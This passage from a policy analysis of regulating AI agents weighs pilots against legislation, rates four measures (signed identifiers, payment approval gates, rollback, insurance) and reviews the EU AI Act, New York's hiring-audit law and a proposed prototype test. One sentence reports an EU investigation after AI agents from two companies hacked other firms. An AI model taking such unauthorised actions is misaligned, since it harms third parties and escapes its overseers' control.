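If the pilot succeeds, the rule averts 20 in harm and costs 6.67 over the remaining two years. If the pilot fails, the government drops the rule and has lost only the 1 it spent on the pilot. Piloting first and legislating at once are equally good when 16.67p = 9, where p is the chance that the rule works, so legislating at once is better if p exceeds 54%.

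The result changes if the government can repeal the rule after a year and would learn as much from that year as from a pilot. If the rule works, the government keeps it and gains the full 20. If it fails, companies have paid for only one year:

legislate, then repeal if it fails = 20p − 3.33 × (1 − p) = 23.33p − 3.33

This beats piloting when 10p exceeds 2.33, so the threshold falls to about 23%.

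| Chance that the rule works | Legislate for three years | Pilot first | Legislate, then repeal if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −4.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 40% | 2.0 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| 60% | 8.0 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

If the government is 40% confident that a rule will work, a permanent law is the worst of the three options and a repealable law is the best. How easily the government can reverse the rule therefore matters about as much as how confident it is.

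### What the calculation leaves out

Governments often fail to repeal rules that don't work. If they repealed only half of those rules, the threshold for legislating first would rise from 23% to about 43%. An expiry date would help, because the legislature would then have to vote to keep the rule.

Companies may also have to pay most of the cost upfront, for example to rebuild their software. If they pay the whole $10 million before the rule takes effect, repealing the rule saves them nothing. Both thresholds are then 45%, so a repealable law no longer has an advantage.

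Real pilots aren't fully informative. Suppose a pilot recognises a working rule 80% of the time and wrongly approves a useless one 5% of the time. Piloting is then less useful, and the threshold for a permanent law falls from 54% to about 46%. A first year under the law may also teach less than a pilot, because every company has to comply, which leaves no comparison group. The government could keep one by phasing in the rule.

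The example treats a dollar of compliance costs and a dollar of harm as equivalent, although different people bear them. It also assumes that harm is steady. If the possible harms include a rare, irreversible disaster, the average of $10 million a year understates the case for acting early. But a rule can also make things worse, for example by pushing users towards agents with fewer safeguards, which strengthens the case for a pilot.

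Above all, nobody knows p for any of these measures. The calculation is still useful because people who disagree about whether to wait can each state the chance of success, cost and averted harm they assume, and see which of these explains their disagreement.

A government can sometimes pass a law and pilot it before it takes effect. Laws often take effect long after they pass, and in Illinois, developers have about 18 months before the first audit year begins. A pilot during that period wouldn't delay the law. In the example, it would still cost $1 million but could save companies the $10 million cost of a useless rule, so skipping it would make sense only if the rule had more than a 90% chance of working. The legislature would have to specify in the law which pilot result would cancel the rule, and companies would need to know the result before they spent much on complying.

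## What developers and regulators can implement

A measure is implementable if developers can build and run it, and regulators can require and check it, at acceptable cost. Even if a pilot shows that a measure reduces harm, a law requiring it will fail if developers can't build it or regulators can't tell who has. An implementable measure can also be useless. For example, any developer could put a blue border around its AI travel agent's window, and any inspector could check for one, but the border wouldn't prevent wrong bookings.

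### What developers need

Suppose a law said that AI agents must promptly reverse wrong bookings. The developer of a travel-booking agent would struggle to comply because its software can only request a cancellation, and the hotel decides whether to grant it. The requirement is also too vague to test. An engineer can check whether the agent sent a cancellation request within ten minutes of a complaint, but not whether it acted "promptly". A "wrong" booking could mean one for the wrong week or just a room the traveller dislikes.

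Cost and delay matter most to small firms and to products that people buy for their speed. The measure also has to be compatible with other firms' models and tools. An AI travel agent may run on one company's model and book through a dozen other companies' websites, so its developer can't introduce a new message format alone.

The last criterion is whether a measure is worth adopting when competitors don't adopt it. Some measures benefit the first company that builds them, while others put it at a disadvantage. A law can remove the disadvantage by making every company comply, but only if the regulator can catch those that don't.

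### What regulators need

A regulator enforcing this law would need legal authority over everyone who has to act, including hotels as well as AI companies. It would also need a clear list of who is covered, so that a firm can't avoid the law by calling its agent an "assistant". The regulator should be able to check compliance itself, for example through test bookings, rather than depend on what companies tell it. Its staff need the expertise to interpret the results.

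Jurisdiction matters because the developer, the deployer and the hotel may be in three different countries. The regulator also needs a way to update technical details without a new law, because a rule written for agents that click through web pages may make little sense once agents book through direct connections.

### Four measures compared

The table applies these criteria to four possible legal duties. Agents would have to sign their web requests and get consent to the amount and the payee before they pay. Deployers would have to be able to undo what their agents do and insure against losses their agents cause to others. The ratings are judgements, and averaging them would be misleading because one serious failure can block a measure that does well on everything else.

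| Criterion | Signed identifiers | Approval gates for payments | Rollback | Mandatory insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the layer | Good | Good | Poor | Mixed |
| Precise enough to test | Good | Good | Poor | Good |
| Cost and delay | Good | Poor | Mixed | Poor |
| Compatibility | Mixed | Good | Poor | Good |
| Value if competitors don't adopt it | Poor | Mixed | Good | Mixed |
| Legal authority | Poor | Mixed | Mixed | Poor |
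| Clear list of who is covered | Poor | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Visible from outside | Mixed | Good | Mixed | Good |
| Staff expertise | Good | Good | Mixed | Good |
| Jurisdiction | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Easy to update | Good | Good | Mixed | Good |
| Most likely to block it | Value if competitors don't adopt it | Cost and delay | Control of the layer | Cost and delay |

A developer controls its own signing keys. Software can check a signature quickly and with little computation, so inspectors would need little special training. A law could refer to the latest version of a technical standard, which would make the law's requirements easy to update. But the standards for using signatures with agents are still drafts, and an agent that sends no signature may look like a person, so inspectors would miss many violations.

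The biggest obstacle to signing is commercial, since a store can block the agents it recognises. In August 2026 a US appeals court set aside Amazon's preliminary injunction against Perplexity's Comet. *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by the Irish law firm William Fry, reports that the court held, on the record before it, that the user directing the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems under the federal computer-fraud law. A store that can't easily exclude agents through the courts has more reason to block them technically, which makes it more useful for an agent to go unrecognised. Legislators could change this by requiring stores to admit signed agents that behave properly.

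Approval gates for payments are much easier to check. The agent's developer controls the checkout step whichever model the agent uses, and an inspector with a test card can see whether money moves before the user consents. A regulator could adjust a price threshold without a new law. A developer that adds a gate voluntarily may win trust but lose customers who dislike interruptions.

Those interruptions are the main obstacle, especially for agents that work overnight. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the burden of oversight can undermine the main reason for using an agent, its ability to work by itself. Legislators will probably respond to complaints about delay by adding exemptions, and with enough of them the rule would protect few people.

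Rollback is worth building even if no competitor has it, but a company can restore only its own records. Hotels, airlines and banks control what else the agent can undo, and each has its own terms and software. Rollback is also hard to test because, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, it needs a clearly defined "safe state" to return to, and after an irreversible action there may not be one.

Rollback can be cheap, as with backups, or expensive, as with refunds. Inspectors could try to cancel test bookings, but they couldn't see whether the deployer had restored its internal records. They would also need to understand many different systems, and the rule would need revising as agents gained new kinds of action. Requiring deployers only to restore their own records within a day would avoid most of these problems.

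Insurance works with any model or tool, and a regulator can check a certificate and raise the minimum cover over time, as many countries do for cars. A deployer that buys cover voluntarily is protected against large claims but pays a premium that uninsured competitors avoid. It also can't control whether an insurer will sell to it. Cover may be expensive because there is so little claims data, and if nobody sells it, requiring it amounts to banning agents.

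All four measures face problems of legal authority, coverage and jurisdiction. The EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to let people stop a system and reverse its output, but most AI travel agents probably aren't high-risk. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models mentions identifiers only as one possible safeguard, and there appears to be no general duty to insure AI agents. Any law imposing these measures would also have to define an agent, and a duty to sign requests would have to cover people who run agents on their own computers. The AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU, but it is difficult to collect a fine from a small developer with no assets there.

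### Where the EU's AI Act strains

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the AI Act covers agents in principle but fits them badly. For example, the Act treats screening job applicants as a high-risk use. The developer of an agent that does this must design it so that people can oversee it, but may leave the employer to set up some of the oversight. The employer must assign competent staff and monitor the agent, but on Gardhouse and colleagues' reading, the Act doesn't clearly require the employer to set up the oversight that the developer specified.

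The agent's developer may also lack the information it needs about the underlying model, because the Act requires little detail from the model's developer. Companies that supply the agent's tools, such as a background-check service, mostly fall outside the Act's categories.

The 2026 amendment to the Act fixes part of this. A company that turns someone else's general-purpose agent into a high-risk one takes on the developer's duties, and the original developer has to provide documentation, disclose known weaknesses and give access for testing. But the original developer doesn't have to do this if it clearly specified that customers shouldn't adapt its product for high-risk uses.

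Enforcement is also divided between the EU's AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and any system built by the same company as its underlying model. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. National authorities supervise other systems. If OpenAI built a hiring agent on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it. If a start-up built one on the same model, a national authority would supervise the agent and the AI Office the model. A faulty model update could make both agents reject older applicants, and neither authority would start with all the evidence.

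Both kinds of authority need experts, who are scarce. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had 125 staff in six units in late 2025. The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice wanted 100 staff in the safety unit alone. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July 2026.

Senior technical staff at the AI Office earn a base salary of about $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute and up to $340,000 at METR. EU staff also receive allowances and tax advantages, so the real gap is probably smaller. The AI Office can also buy some expertise. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, its recent call for tenders includes work on evaluating the safety and security of agents.

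### What the EU has clarified

The same Commission page says the Act's existing definitions are sufficient to cover agents, but calls its regulatory considerations "only preliminary". More detailed guidance on who has which duties has since appeared.

It has long been hard to tell which systems are high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study, published before the Act's final text, in which experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, would count a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer wouldn't be enough if the provider's other materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

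This would close an easy loophole for developers of general-purpose agents. The draft also addresses agentic systems directly, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. But the guidelines are not strictly binding (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *AI Act Update*), and the duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027.

In November the Commission published guidelines on the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. According to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), a deployer is whoever takes responsibility for deciding to use a system and for how it is used, even without technical control. A corporate travel agency that chooses an AI agent and sets its spending limits would therefore be a deployer. This definition makes it clearer which companies are covered, but it can give duties to a company that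 can't change the software.

Enforcement has started too. Mondaq reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, some about model safety and monitoring. In October, *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. If it doesn't, the Office lacks legal authority over them, and more staff wouldn't help.

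### New York's audits of hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 shows the risk of letting companies decide whether a rule covers them. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people have had to get an independent audit for race and gender bias every year, post the results online, and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

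These counts don't show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. If a tenth of the 391 employers used a covered tool, 18 reports would mean a compliance rate of about 46%. If 60% did, the rate would be under 8%. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases like this, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

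Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. Even these audits may be hard to compare. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules don't specify whether an audit should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. Two auditors could therefore follow the rules and reach different results for the same employer.

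The New York State Comptroller later reviewed the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and found it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed 32 posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The city relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department, so a lack of complaints was not evidence that employers were complying.

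The department also hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, and hiring more experts wouldn't have fixed that. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

Legislators writing rules for agents should base coverage on something an outsider can observe. An inspector can check whether an agent is able to make payments, but not whether it "substantially" replaces a person's judgement inside a company. The New York results can't show how many agent developers would comply with a similar rule, because a few large developers are easier to watch than thousands of employers. They also can't show whether audits reduce discrimination, because nobody knows which employers the law covered.

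### Promises to the White House

Voluntary commitments avoid disputes about legal authority, but they are no easier to check. In 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House to take steps on safety, security and public trust. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies' public conduct against those promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

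The study found that many commitments were vague and that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor them. A low score could mean that a company broke a promise, or that it kept it without publishing anything. A company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its models from theft, for example. The scores also don't measure harm, so they can't show that OpenAI's products were safer than Apple's.

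A commitment about agents should specify what the company will publish and when. For example, a promise to report twice a year how many actions an agent takes after a user presses stop would be easy to score, whereas "We will let users stop our agents" is hard to score. An outside tester could also check the reported figures. The White House accord of 2026 does add an external auditor, but not a common testing method.

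### Policy prototyping

Regulators can use policy prototyping to find unclear definitions and unworkable requirements before a rule takes effect. Companies try to comply with a draft of the rule and record what compliance costs, where the wording is ambiguous and which requirements they fail to meet. Unlike most regulatory sandboxes, policy prototyping tests the rule rather than a product, and regulators don't have to waive any requirements.

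The best-known programme is Open Loop, which Meta runs with governments, researchers and other companies. In an early test, reported in 2021, ten European AI companies used a handbook to try to follow a draft law on assessing the risks of automated decisions. A later test covered parts of the EU's AI Act while it was still a proposal. Exercises like these are a good way to find phrases that lawyers consider clear but engineers can't turn into tasks.

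Meta has a conflict of interest because it is subject to the kind of rules it tests. The 2021 report recommended identifying high-risk uses through a risk-assessment procedure instead of a fixed list. This may be good advice, but it could also give companies the kind of discretion that made New York's law hard to enforce. Gardhouse and colleagues note that Meta has also refused to sign the EU's code of practice.

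Findings that a draft rule is confusingly worded are probably fairly reliable no matter who funds them, because anyone can read the draft and check. Findings about cost deserve more suspicion, since every participant gains if legislators think a rule is expensive.

### A prototype test of the EU's confirmation rule

Article 26 of the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would be a good rule to test. The Commission proposed the act on 11 November, and the European Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate it. The article covers companies that offer consumers software that can conclude contracts for them. As William Fry explains, a consumer would choose on first use whether to confirm every contract, only some (such as those above a certain price), or none. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest with the merchant,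 it would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation whatever the consumer chose. Financial services would be exempt.

The Commission would recruit 12 companies: four that make independent shopping or travel agents, four retailers with their own assistants, and four small firms that build on another company's model. A public research body would run the test, pay participants a flat fee and publish the results without needing their approval. The work would take about three months:

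1. Each company decides, without consulting the others, whether the article covers its product.
2. Each company answers 20 written cases about whether the agent has to ask for confirmation. Staff from three national authorities answer the same cases.
3. The companies build the required screens into test versions. They log their hours and every question that the text doesn't settle.
4. Testers make 120 purchases through each test version, half of which require confirmation.
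5. The organisers redraft the unclear passages and give the cases to 12 new companies.

The cases should include situations that are likely to cause disputes:

- A retailer's assistant proposes the retailer's own shampoo. William Fry points out that, on one reading, such an assistant could never buy from its own catalogue without asking.
- A hotel pays commission to the booking site that the agent uses, but not to the agent's maker.
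- A traveller sets a limit of €200, and the room costs €190 plus €15 in local tax payable on arrival.
- An employee uses a consumer travel agent to book the Lisbon conference trip, and may not count as a consumer.

| What the organisers record | Result that should lead to a redraft |
|---|---|
| Companies' answers to each case | Fewer than 10 of the 12 agree |
| Authorities' answers to each case | The three authorities disagree |
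| Staff hours | Small firms need more than twice as many as large ones |
| Missed confirmations | A company that tried to comply misses more than 3 of 60 |
| Number of prompts | Some agents have to ask about nearly every purchase |
| Visibility | Testers can't tell which purchases involve a commission |

If companies were evenly split on a case and answered independently, at least 10 of the 12 would agree about 4% of the time, so few ambiguous cases would pass. To check the reported costs, the organisers could hire an independent team to build the same screens for an open-source agent and compare the hours.

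The article seems most likely to fail the visibility test. A tester can see whether an agent asks before it buys, but can't see commissions, which are set out in private contracts. Regulators would need access to those contracts, or a public register of payments between merchants and agent providers.

Twelve volunteers couldn't provide a reliable estimate of costs across the whole market, and a prototype wouldn't show whether confirmation saves consumers money. Testing for savings would require a randomised trial like the one described for approval gates. The prototype could probably finish before the negotiators agree on a text, and the trial could follow during the 12 months between the law's entry into force and the date its rules apply.
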